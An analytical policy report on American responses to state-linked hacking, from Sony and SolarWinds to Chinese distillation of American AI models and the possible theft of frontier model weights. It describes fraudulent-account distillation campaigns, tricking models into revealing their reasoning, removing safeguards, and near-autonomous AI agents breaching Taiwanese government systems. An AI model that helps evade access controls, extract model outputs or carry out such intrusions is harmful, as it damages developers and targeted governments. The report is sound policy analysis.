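The United States and Israel were at war with Iran at the time, and Handala called the attack retaliation, citing a strike on a school in Minab. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) noted that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role that day. On 20 March the Justice Department blamed Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, according to GoTrust's *Handala Wipes 200,000 Stryker Devices*.

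Nine days was fast, given that the government took 25 days to blame North Korea for the Sony hack and more than a year to confirm Iran's role in the Las Vegas Sands attack. But it is hard to tell whether the United States punished Iran specifically for the Stryker attack. American forces were already striking Iran, so new sanctions would have added little, and any military or cyber response could have gone unnoticed within the wider campaign.

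### The cases side by side

The responses below are American unless marked otherwise. "Wide spread" means the attack reached many organisations that the hackers had no particular interest in.

| Case | Destruction | Coercion or retaliation | Commercial gain | Wide spread | Victims | Relations with the attacker's state | Strongest known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, 2011–13 | No, disruption only | Retaliation | No | No | Major American banks | Iran: hostile, later a nuclear deal | Charges (2016) and sanctions (2017) |
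| PLA thefts, charged 2014 | No | No | Yes | No | Five industrial companies and a union | China: major trading partner | Charges |
| Las Vegas Sands, 2014 | Yes | Retaliation | No | No | One casino company | Iran: hostile, in nuclear talks | Public attribution |
| Sony, 2014 | Yes | Coercion | No | No | One film studio | North Korea: hostile, almost no trade | Sanctions within six weeks, later charges |
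| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Organisations in at least 64 countries | Russia: hostile, under sanctions | Sanctions and charges |
| Equifax, 2017 | No | No | Doubtful | No | One credit reporting company | China: major trading partner | Charges |
| APT10, charged 2018 | No | No | Yes | No | Service providers and their clients in at least 12 countries | China: trade war | Charges, later EU sanctions |
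| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes | About 100 companies and nine federal agencies | Russia: hostile, under sanctions | Sanctions, debt limits and expulsions |
| Exchange, 2021 | No | No | Not shown | Yes | More than 12,700 American organisations | China: major trading partner | Joint condemnation, later charges and an extradition |
| Salt Typhoon | No | No | No | No | American and foreign telephone companies | China: trade dispute, then truce | Sanctions on one company |
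| Stryker, 2026 | Yes | Retaliation | No | No | One medical equipment company | Iran: at war | Public attribution |

Destruction only partly explains which attacks drew punishment. Hackers wiped computers at both Sony and Sands in the same year, but only the Sony attack led to a presidential sanctions order. The SolarWinds hack also led to sanctions, although officials alleged no damage to any system.

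The attack on Sony differed from the one on Sands because it involved coercion, but it is the only clear case of coercion in the table. In 2017, a hacker who had once worked for the Iranian military threatened to release episodes of *Game of Thrones* unless HBO paid $6 million. Prosecutors charged him but did not present the threat as a foreign state's attack on free speech. The comparison with Sony is imperfect because he wanted money, while North Korea wanted to stop a film.

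A commercial motive predicts criminal charges quite well. All seven sets of charges against Chinese hackers that Hinck and Maurer examined alleged economic espionage. Equifax is an exception, since prosecutors charged Chinese officers over a theft of data that was probably valuable mainly to spies. A commercial motive does not predict sanctions, however. When the United States charged the APT10 hackers in December 2018, the Justice Department reportedly also wanted to sanction several companies, but the Treasury objected that this would escalate the trade war.

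Russia was punished over NotPetya and SolarWinds partly because those attacks spread widely, but the Exchange hackers were at least as indiscriminate and China at first received only condemnation. The number of victims is an even worse predictor of punishment. An attack on one film studio drew a faster and harsher response than the compromise of mail servers at thousands of organisations.

The victim's sector does not determine whether an attack is punished either. Banks are critical infrastructure, but the government waited years before publicly accusing their attackers. Only two of the 24 sets of charges that Hinck and Maurer studied concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, although protecting it is one of the main rules the United States promotes.

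Washington's relations with the attacker's state are the explanation that best fits the record. It imposed sanctions quickly on North Korea and heavily on Russia, where it had little trade left to lose, and was more careful with China and with Iran during the nuclear talks. But some criminal charges don't fit this pattern. Prosecutors announced the charges in the bank case while relations with Iran were improving, and they charged the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok in 2018, while the Trump administration was negotiating with his government.

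Both exceptions are criminal charges, possibly because the Justice Department decides for itself whether to prosecute, although other departments may discuss the timing. The Treasury and the White House control sanctions and can weigh them against a trade deal. Good relations therefore seem to limit sanctions more than charges. The Salt Typhoon sanctions of January 2025 show that this limit is weak when sanctions target a single company.

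Eleven cases are too few to separate this many explanations. North Korea, for example, was both the attacker that used coercion and the one with the least American trade, so the Sony case alone cannot show which mattered more. The selection is also skewed towards hacks that became famous. The Congressional Research Service lists 30 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the government attributed to states, many of them little known. The last column would also miss any covert replies.

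European data suggest that publicity also influences whether governments respond. Bund and colleagues graded incidents in EU member states from 2022 to 2024 by intensity. Governments responded politically to 19.4 per cent of incidents in the lowest category, 25.5 per cent in the next and 33.3 per cent in the sixth, but paid less attention to individual incidents in the categories between. The low-level incidents included floods of traffic that briefly took public websites offline, where officials wanted to reassure people who had noticed. A statement alone counted as a political response, and many of the victims were not companies, but the finding fits the contrast between Sony's very public leaks and the months of silence at Sands.

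### Did Chinese hackers stop stealing?

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can prove why an attack did not happen. *Cyber Deterrence is Overrated*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, says that deterrence requires a clear and credible threat, and that each side must know enough about the other's abilities and intentions to weigh the consequences. American practice does not meet the first condition very well, because a Chinese officer who studied the table could not easily predict how the United States would respond to the next theft.

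The best available test of deterrence is the fall in Chinese hacking after 2014. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that the company suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. It counts 262 successful remote entries into victims' networks from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations.

The number of intrusions active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A long intrusion could count in several months, so the figures include ongoing intrusions as well as new ones. FireEye drew the figures from its own investigations and its customers' networks, so it could miss victims who had hired another company or never noticed the intrusion.

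Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping the promise Xi Jinping made in his 2015 understanding with Obama, but the decline in intrusions that FireEye recorded began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The timing fits the indictment of the PLA officers much better, since prosecutors announced it in May 2014. In June, Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find data on American military aircraft. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took the arrest even more seriously than the indictment. The threat of sanctions also seems to have had some effect. Shortly before Xi's 2015 visit, China arrested some hackers on a list the United States had supplied.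 The Cipher Brief called the arrests an obvious response to the threat.

But Xi had his own reasons to control military hackers. He was centralising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends, so officers who hacked companies for personal profit would have had to be careful whatever Washington did. The largest reorganisation came in December 2015, too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign had begun almost three years earlier. In 2013, private companies also began publishing detailed accounts of Chinese hacking. FireEye thought all these pressures had contributed, though it had an interest in stressing publicity because it had released one of the best-known accounts itself.

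Spying may also have fallen less than it appeared to. MIT Technology Review reported a common view that the groups had just become less conspicuous. The researcher Greg Austin thought China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. Hackers who once copied everything on a solar company's network would have taken its prices along with its designs, and investigators would have counted that as commercial spying. More selective hackers might steal only the designs and leave fewer traces.

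Some of the hacking also moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, and by early 2018 researchers reported that theft of trade secrets had increased again. The APT10 case especially weakens the claim that deterrence worked. According to the American charges, the group was breaking into service providers from about 2014, when FireEye's count began to fall. Breaking into one provider could give access to many clients, so theft could be extensive even when few intrusions were detected.

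FireEye's cases show how hard it was to tell whether China was keeping its promise. Between August 2015 and March 2016, hackers who had broken into an American technology company collected files on navigation software, which could have helped either the Chinese military or a Chinese manufacturer. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies connected with semiconductors, but FireEye did not see them take any data.

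American pressure probably reduced the most conspicuous PLA theft for a few years. The evidence does not show that the pressure reduced the total amount of valuable information China stole, and it cannot separate the effect of the indictment from that of Xi's reforms.

### Do charges and sanctions deter?

Hinck and Maurer found that the United States brought 24 sets of charges against 93 people between 2013 and 2019 over suspected state hacking or influence operations. Police had arrested only 6 per cent of them. No case named a senior official. Hinck and Maurer concluded that charges did not appear to harm hostile governments enough to make them stop.

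Their study carefully records what prosecutors did, but it does not compare charged groups with similar groups that escaped charges, so it cannot show how much more hacking there would have been without prosecutions. It does show why charges are a slow form of deterrence. In May 2020 the researchers were still puzzled that nobody had been charged over NotPetya, and prosecutors announced charges only that October.

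The evidence on sanctions is no better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* describes a report that found little consistent data on whether sanctions froze assets, reduced hacking or deterred anyone. The report found that sanctions worked best alongside charges, diplomatic statements, seizures or covert disruption. DIGIT, covering the same report, noted that some intelligence officers are praised and protected at home, while coordinated sanctions have seriously disrupted some criminal groups, whose members need to move money and trust their partners.

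The latest European figures show no sign that punishment deters attacks. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counted 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 a year earlier, but the number of affected organisations rose from 357 to 388. More than 69 per cent of the operations it attributed to Russian actors included some disruption, up from 55 per cent, although Russia was under heavy sanctions throughout. The war in Ukraine is an obvious reason for the increase, so these figures do not prove that sanctions failed.

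One police operation was an unusually direct test of deterrence. In July 2025, police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. They damaged its infrastructure, arrested two people and issued seven warrants. The group went quiet, then returned on 23 July, six days after the operation ended, with more attacks and a stronger focus on critical infrastructure. American and allied agencies later said that an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin had established the group, which may explain how it recovered so quickly.

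Europe, however, has rarely tried coordinated punishment. Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 for a specific attack on an EU member, and only one incident that drew a political response from more than one member state. Because responses have been weak and scattered, their weak results are little evidence of what a consistent policy could achieve.

### The case for acting anyway

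Defenders of criminal charges often say critics judge the charges by the wrong standard. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division when it charged the PLA officers, said prosecutions alone would not solve the problem "and that was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). He wanted the government to use sanctions more often against foreign companies that profited from stolen secrets.

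Punishment can have benefits even if it does not change a hostile government's mind. After Western governments published the names of Russian GRU officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used vehicle records to identify 305 people who may have worked for the agency. Charges over the hack of Yahoo led to the arrest in Canada of Karim Baratov, who had hacked for Russian intelligence. Chatham House describes how Ukraine's allies use sanctions and prosecutions to make it more expensive for Russia to recruit and keep hackers like him. Hinck and Maurer compare this work to policing organised crime, where police do not expect one case to end the problem.

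Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen (2024) argue similarly in *The Attribution Dividend* that European governments have largely exhausted sanctions against the main hostile states and should concentrate on making hacking slower and more expensive. An American operation fits that advice. In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to find targets and hide their traffic. The hackers would have to rebuild those services whether or not they feared punishment.

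The announcement also damaged the government's own credibility. The first version listed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. The revised version called them targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*).

Punishment may also help establish rules. The PLA charges seem to have helped produce the 2015 ban on commercial theft, and when the United States accused China of breaking it in 2018, twelve allies criticised China too. John Demers, Carlin's successor, argued that the rule was real because the rest of the world was not committing such theft, since 90 per cent of the economic espionage cases his department had charged in eight years involved China. That figure is weak evidence because it also depends on whom American prosecutors investigate. But allies seem more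 willing to object to a theft when an agreed rule forbids it.

### When AI does the hacking

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI makes Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. One example is a July 2026 attack on Taiwan that the Israeli security company Dream called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

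Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other open models to find targets and write malware. American AI companies can report customers who misuse their models, but Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not publish such incidents. If hackers run an open model on their own machines, there may be no AI company monitoring its use.

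Hacking by AI agents could weaken criminal charges more than other responses, because a prosecutor has to charge a particular person. Investigators identified earlier hackers partly through human habits, such as reusing code, using personal email accounts and pausing for lunch in Shanghai. AI agents can work without breaks and write different code for each victim. The sanctions after the Sony hack needed only a finding that North Korea was responsible, so a government could still impose sanctions if it knew the country but not the hacker.

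Attacks that use AI still leave some human traces, because someone has to choose the targets, pay for servers and collect the stolen files. The contractor behind QScan worked for Chinese intelligence and military clients. Investigators eventually traced its services, but Lee dates its operations back to May 2018. For attacks on EU targets, Bund and colleagues found that the time from break-in to public attribution had fallen steadily since 2020, partly because criminals and activists advertise their own work. Those figures end in 2024, before the attack on Taiwan. Dream could identify the two open-source frameworks behind the agents in that attack, but not the AI model they used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit.

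## How have governments answered theft from AI companies so far?

Governments have responded to two kinds of theft from AI companies, with most of the response coming from the United States. In one, an engineer copied Google's files while he was setting up a business in China. In the other, Chinese AI companies used false names to open thousands of accounts with American AI companies and trained their own models on the answers. Neither required hacking into the victims' networks, and American officials have not shown that the Chinese government ordered any of it.

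### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files in 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software Google's data centres used to train large AI models. Some of the files allegedly described chips Google had designed to get ahead of Amazon and Microsoft and depend less on Nvidia.

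Ding was an insider, so investigators had no intrusion to trace. Proving whom he was stealing for was harder. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

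Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Ding received 12 months. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

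The PLA officers charged in 2014 worked for the Chinese state. Ding wanted to start a company in China, which does not necessarily mean he was stealing for its government.

### Sanctions on the people who stood to gain

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given the start-up seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Ding had advertised his experience at Google and claimed that his company could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure.

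The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The president must determine that a foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a "significant" theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The act also covers anyone who significantly supported the theft, and the chief executives and directors of the foreign companies involved. It applies even if no foreign government was involved.

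King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act, lists twelve penalties for companies. The president must choose at least five. They include:

- freezing the company's property in the United States;
- putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell it;
- stopping American banks from lending it more than $10 million;
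- banning foreign exchange and banking transactions that fall under American jurisdiction;
- banning Americans from investing in it;
- excluding it from federal contracts;
- barring its officers from the United States.

For individuals the act prescribes frozen property and a visa ban.

The State Department first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day under Executive Order 13694. That case also began with an insider, Peter Williams, a general manager who sold his employer's exploits to the broker. He received 87 months in prison.

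OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury's official listing, shows that MiraclePlus's funds received the same five penalties as Operation Zero: frozen property, a limit on loans, two bans on transactions and a ban on investment. The law requires at least five penalties, but frozen property alone is severe for a business that needs American banks. MiraclePlus may not need them much, since two of the sanctioned funds are renminbi funds.

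The State Department acted two months after Chhabria found no adequate proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. It could do so because the act's test is who profited from the theft and how much it threatens the United States, and officials apply that test without a jury. They evidently thought the secrets of training large models were important enough to meet it, even if the man who took them had been disorganised.

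China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It said that China's achievements in AI came from its own research and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four methods of distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers. A developer can ask a stronger model to write practice problems with solutions, or trick it into revealing the reasoning behind its answers, and train its own model on the text. The developer can also have the stronger model remove errors from existing training data. Or it can have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts at hard tasks, such as converting a whole program to another programming language, so that training can reward whatever worked.

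In February 2026 three American companies described this happening on a large scale. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its model Gemini.

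The companies behind the fraudulent accounts bought access from resellers who ran networks of accounts and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used only 6.4 billion tokens in one important stage of training R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how much DeepSeek got from Claude, because MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges.

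No one knows how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that, but so could a decision to work on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would not go to such trouble for nothing. That is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it does little to show how far behind the companies would be without it.

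### Is it theft?

Distillation is a standard technique that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development. He objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

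The deception is the best reason to call it theft. A company that invents thousands of customers to get around a ban on its country knows the seller has refused it. It then avoids much of the cost of developing a strong model and may leave out the original's safeguards.

Trade secret law fits distillation less well, because a trade secret has to be secret and an AI company sells its model's answers to the public. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether answers extracted in bulk count as trade secrets, and advises against starting with the act that the State Department used in the Ding case. It suggests that the American law against unauthorised access to computers may fit better, because the distillers used false credentials. Executive Order 13694 might also cover the practice.

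Another objection is that American labs are being hypocritical, since they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, in ways that may also have broken rules. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". The objection weakens the companies' moral complaint much more than the government's. The Chinese military has bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models, and Washington can reasonably worry about it getting better ones, whether or not the people who wrote the training data were paid.

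Not all the alleged victims want a political answer. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios in July that distillation was "definitely a technical issue". He said it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

### Accusations without penalties

The White House made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4, that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), he conceded that the copies did not match the originals overall, but said they could appear to on selected tests, at a fraction of the cost. He also alleged that distillers could deliberately remove a model's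 security measures, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The government made mild promises in the memorandum. It would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

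Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compared these steps to the ineffective ones Washington took during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thought export controls on chips would do far more, and noted that Kratsios had not mentioned them. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing about two weeks later.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". It also complained of "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", and the foreign ministry said the United States was smearing China's AI industry, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

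Beijing has some grounds for suspecting protectionism. In a joint report on Chinese AI models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing illicit extraction. It also found that Chinese models were spreading through the American economy because they were cheap and nearly as good, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at that price. A ban on the Chinese models would punish the alleged theft and also remove a rival that American companies are struggling to match. The committee added that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

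The accusations became more specific in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build its own model, Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when such campaigns crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

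### The bill in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add a formal process. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. It defines an attack as querying such a model to copy it or train a competitor while evading the owner's controls, according to LegisLetter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

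Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which companies had carried out such attacks and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then vote on whether to put those companies on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that a president who can withhold sanctions can use them to bargain. The record of the past decade suggests that the president might also not impose them at all.

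The Center for Data Innovation supports the idea of the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), but thinks its definition of an attack relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at will, so a private contract could determine who faces federal sanctions. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports a worry that the government might name the accused largely on the word of American AI companies, which compete with them.

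The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In October, members of both parties proposed a gentler measure that would have the federal standards agency write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

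### Does Beijing have to be involved?

The US government made its fullest accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their work. The agencies announced no penalties, but advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter the answers they gave to suspected distillers.

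The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a much weaker accusation than those made over Sony or SolarWinds. China would be legally responsible for the companies' actions if it had directed or controlled them, but if it was only aware of them, Washington could at most argue that China should have stopped them. CNAS thought the campaigns might have been coordinated because three companies used such similar methods, but renting accounts from the same kind of reseller would also make companies' methods look similar.

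The advisory also wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is still careless in a document whose evidence readers cannot see and must take on trust.

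American officials have little need to prove that Beijing gave orders, because few of their tools require it.

| Tool | Must the case involve a foreign government? | What else officials must show | Use over AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage charge | Yes, as the intended or known beneficiary | Theft of a trade secret, beyond reasonable doubt | Ding: thrown out, under appeal |
| Trade secret theft charge | No | Theft of a trade secret, beyond reasonable doubt | Ding: 12 months in prison |
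| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | No | Significant theft and a significant threat to the country | Five Chinese entities, over Ding's theft |
| Entity List | No | Reasonable cause to believe a company acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy | Z.AI in January 2025, for helping to modernise the military |
| Proposed model theft act | No | An extraction attack on a closed American model | Not law by mid-November |

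The act before the U.S. Congress would make the government's role even less important, because an "entity of concern" could be any foreign person who tries to extract a closed American model, wherever they are based.

Z.AI, listed in the table and also called Zhipu, had been on the Entity List for well over a year when, according to the agencies, it distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its case suggests that the list offers limited protection against this kind of theft, because a listing makes it harder to buy American chips but does not close false accounts.

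### What held Washington back

In 2025, before any of these accusations, a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List as security risks. The administration did not go ahead because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The case against DeepSeek went well beyond copied answers and included its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The administration halted sanctions over Salt Typhoon for a similar reason.

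China can also retaliate. Limits on mineral exports are the most serious risk, according to Just Security's article on imposing costs, because the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths. Beijing could do little direct harm to American AI labs, which do little business in China. Sanctions would also hurt American companies, many of which have built products on Chinese models. These risks help explain why the US government sanctioned an obscure start-up and its investors in October but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

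### The November chip rule

On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that could hurt the accused companies more than any of the threats. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries, and the rule does not mention distillation as its purpose.

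An American rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule also abolishes the export control category for model weights, which was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

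The rule and the labs' own defences seem to be having an effect. Z.AI has missed its target of releasing a new flagship model in November, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computers. However, the rule is only weeks old, and a company that has fallen behind schedule may exaggerate the effect of American measures to excuse the delay.

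Washington could restrict the chips without deciding whether distillation is theft, who ordered it or how much harm it did. The limits apply equally to Moonshot and to Chinese companies that have never opened a false account, so they are a poor way to show Beijing which conduct is unacceptable. But they let officials avoid the problems of proof that caused the espionage case against Ding to fail.

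Concern about relations with China persisted. On the day the administration announced the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. Reporters asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported.

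### China's complaints about American hacking

China says that its technology companies are victims too. In late January 2025, as its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media reported that attacks had come from internet addresses in the United States. The addresses alone do not show who was behind the attacks, and Beijing does not appear to have formally accused the American government.

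Chinese officials had been more direct a month earlier. In December 2024 the country's cybersecurity emergency centre, CNCERT, said that a suspected American intelligence agency had broken into a Chinese research institute that designs advanced materials and a large Chinese energy technology company, and had stolen trade secrets from both.

This is close to what American prosecutors said about Westinghouse and SolarWorld ten years earlier. But CNCERT did not name an American company that received the secrets, so by Washington's own distinction this may have been ordinary spying. China seems to have responded to both complaints mainly with publicity.

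## What if a state stole a frontier model's weights?

Ding worked for Google, and the companies accused of distillation signed up as customers. Neither case shows what the US government would do if foreign spies broke into an AI lab and stole a model's weights.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets into the network of a private American lab and copies the weights of its best model. The spies don't delete anything or make any demands, and customers notice no change. Months later, the lab's engineers find signs of a very large data transfer. American intelligence agencies privately conclude which service did it, but they cannot tell what it has done with the copy.

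### How likely is such a theft?

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or help a thief reach them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. It also defined five security levels by the attackers that a lab could probably stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs, and hackers who attack at random. The lab uses ordinary protections such as multifactor authentication.
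- **Level 2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The lab keeps its weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines.
- **Level 3:** criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy.
- **Level 4:** most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 of these a year. The lab isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.
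- **Level 5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes these attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

The speed limit at level 4 works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, and the lab would have time to notice the theft.

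A lab therefore needs at least level 4 security to keep out a competent foreign service. The December 2026 reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against China, as Faisal recounts.

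Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had already conceded that no frontier developer could stop state hackers who chain together unknown software flaws, and described such attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

The labs have a commercial reason to keep their security as it is. Rosen said that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

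Although defences are weak, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and no state was known to be behind either leak.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. There are also signs that spies are interested in the labs. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

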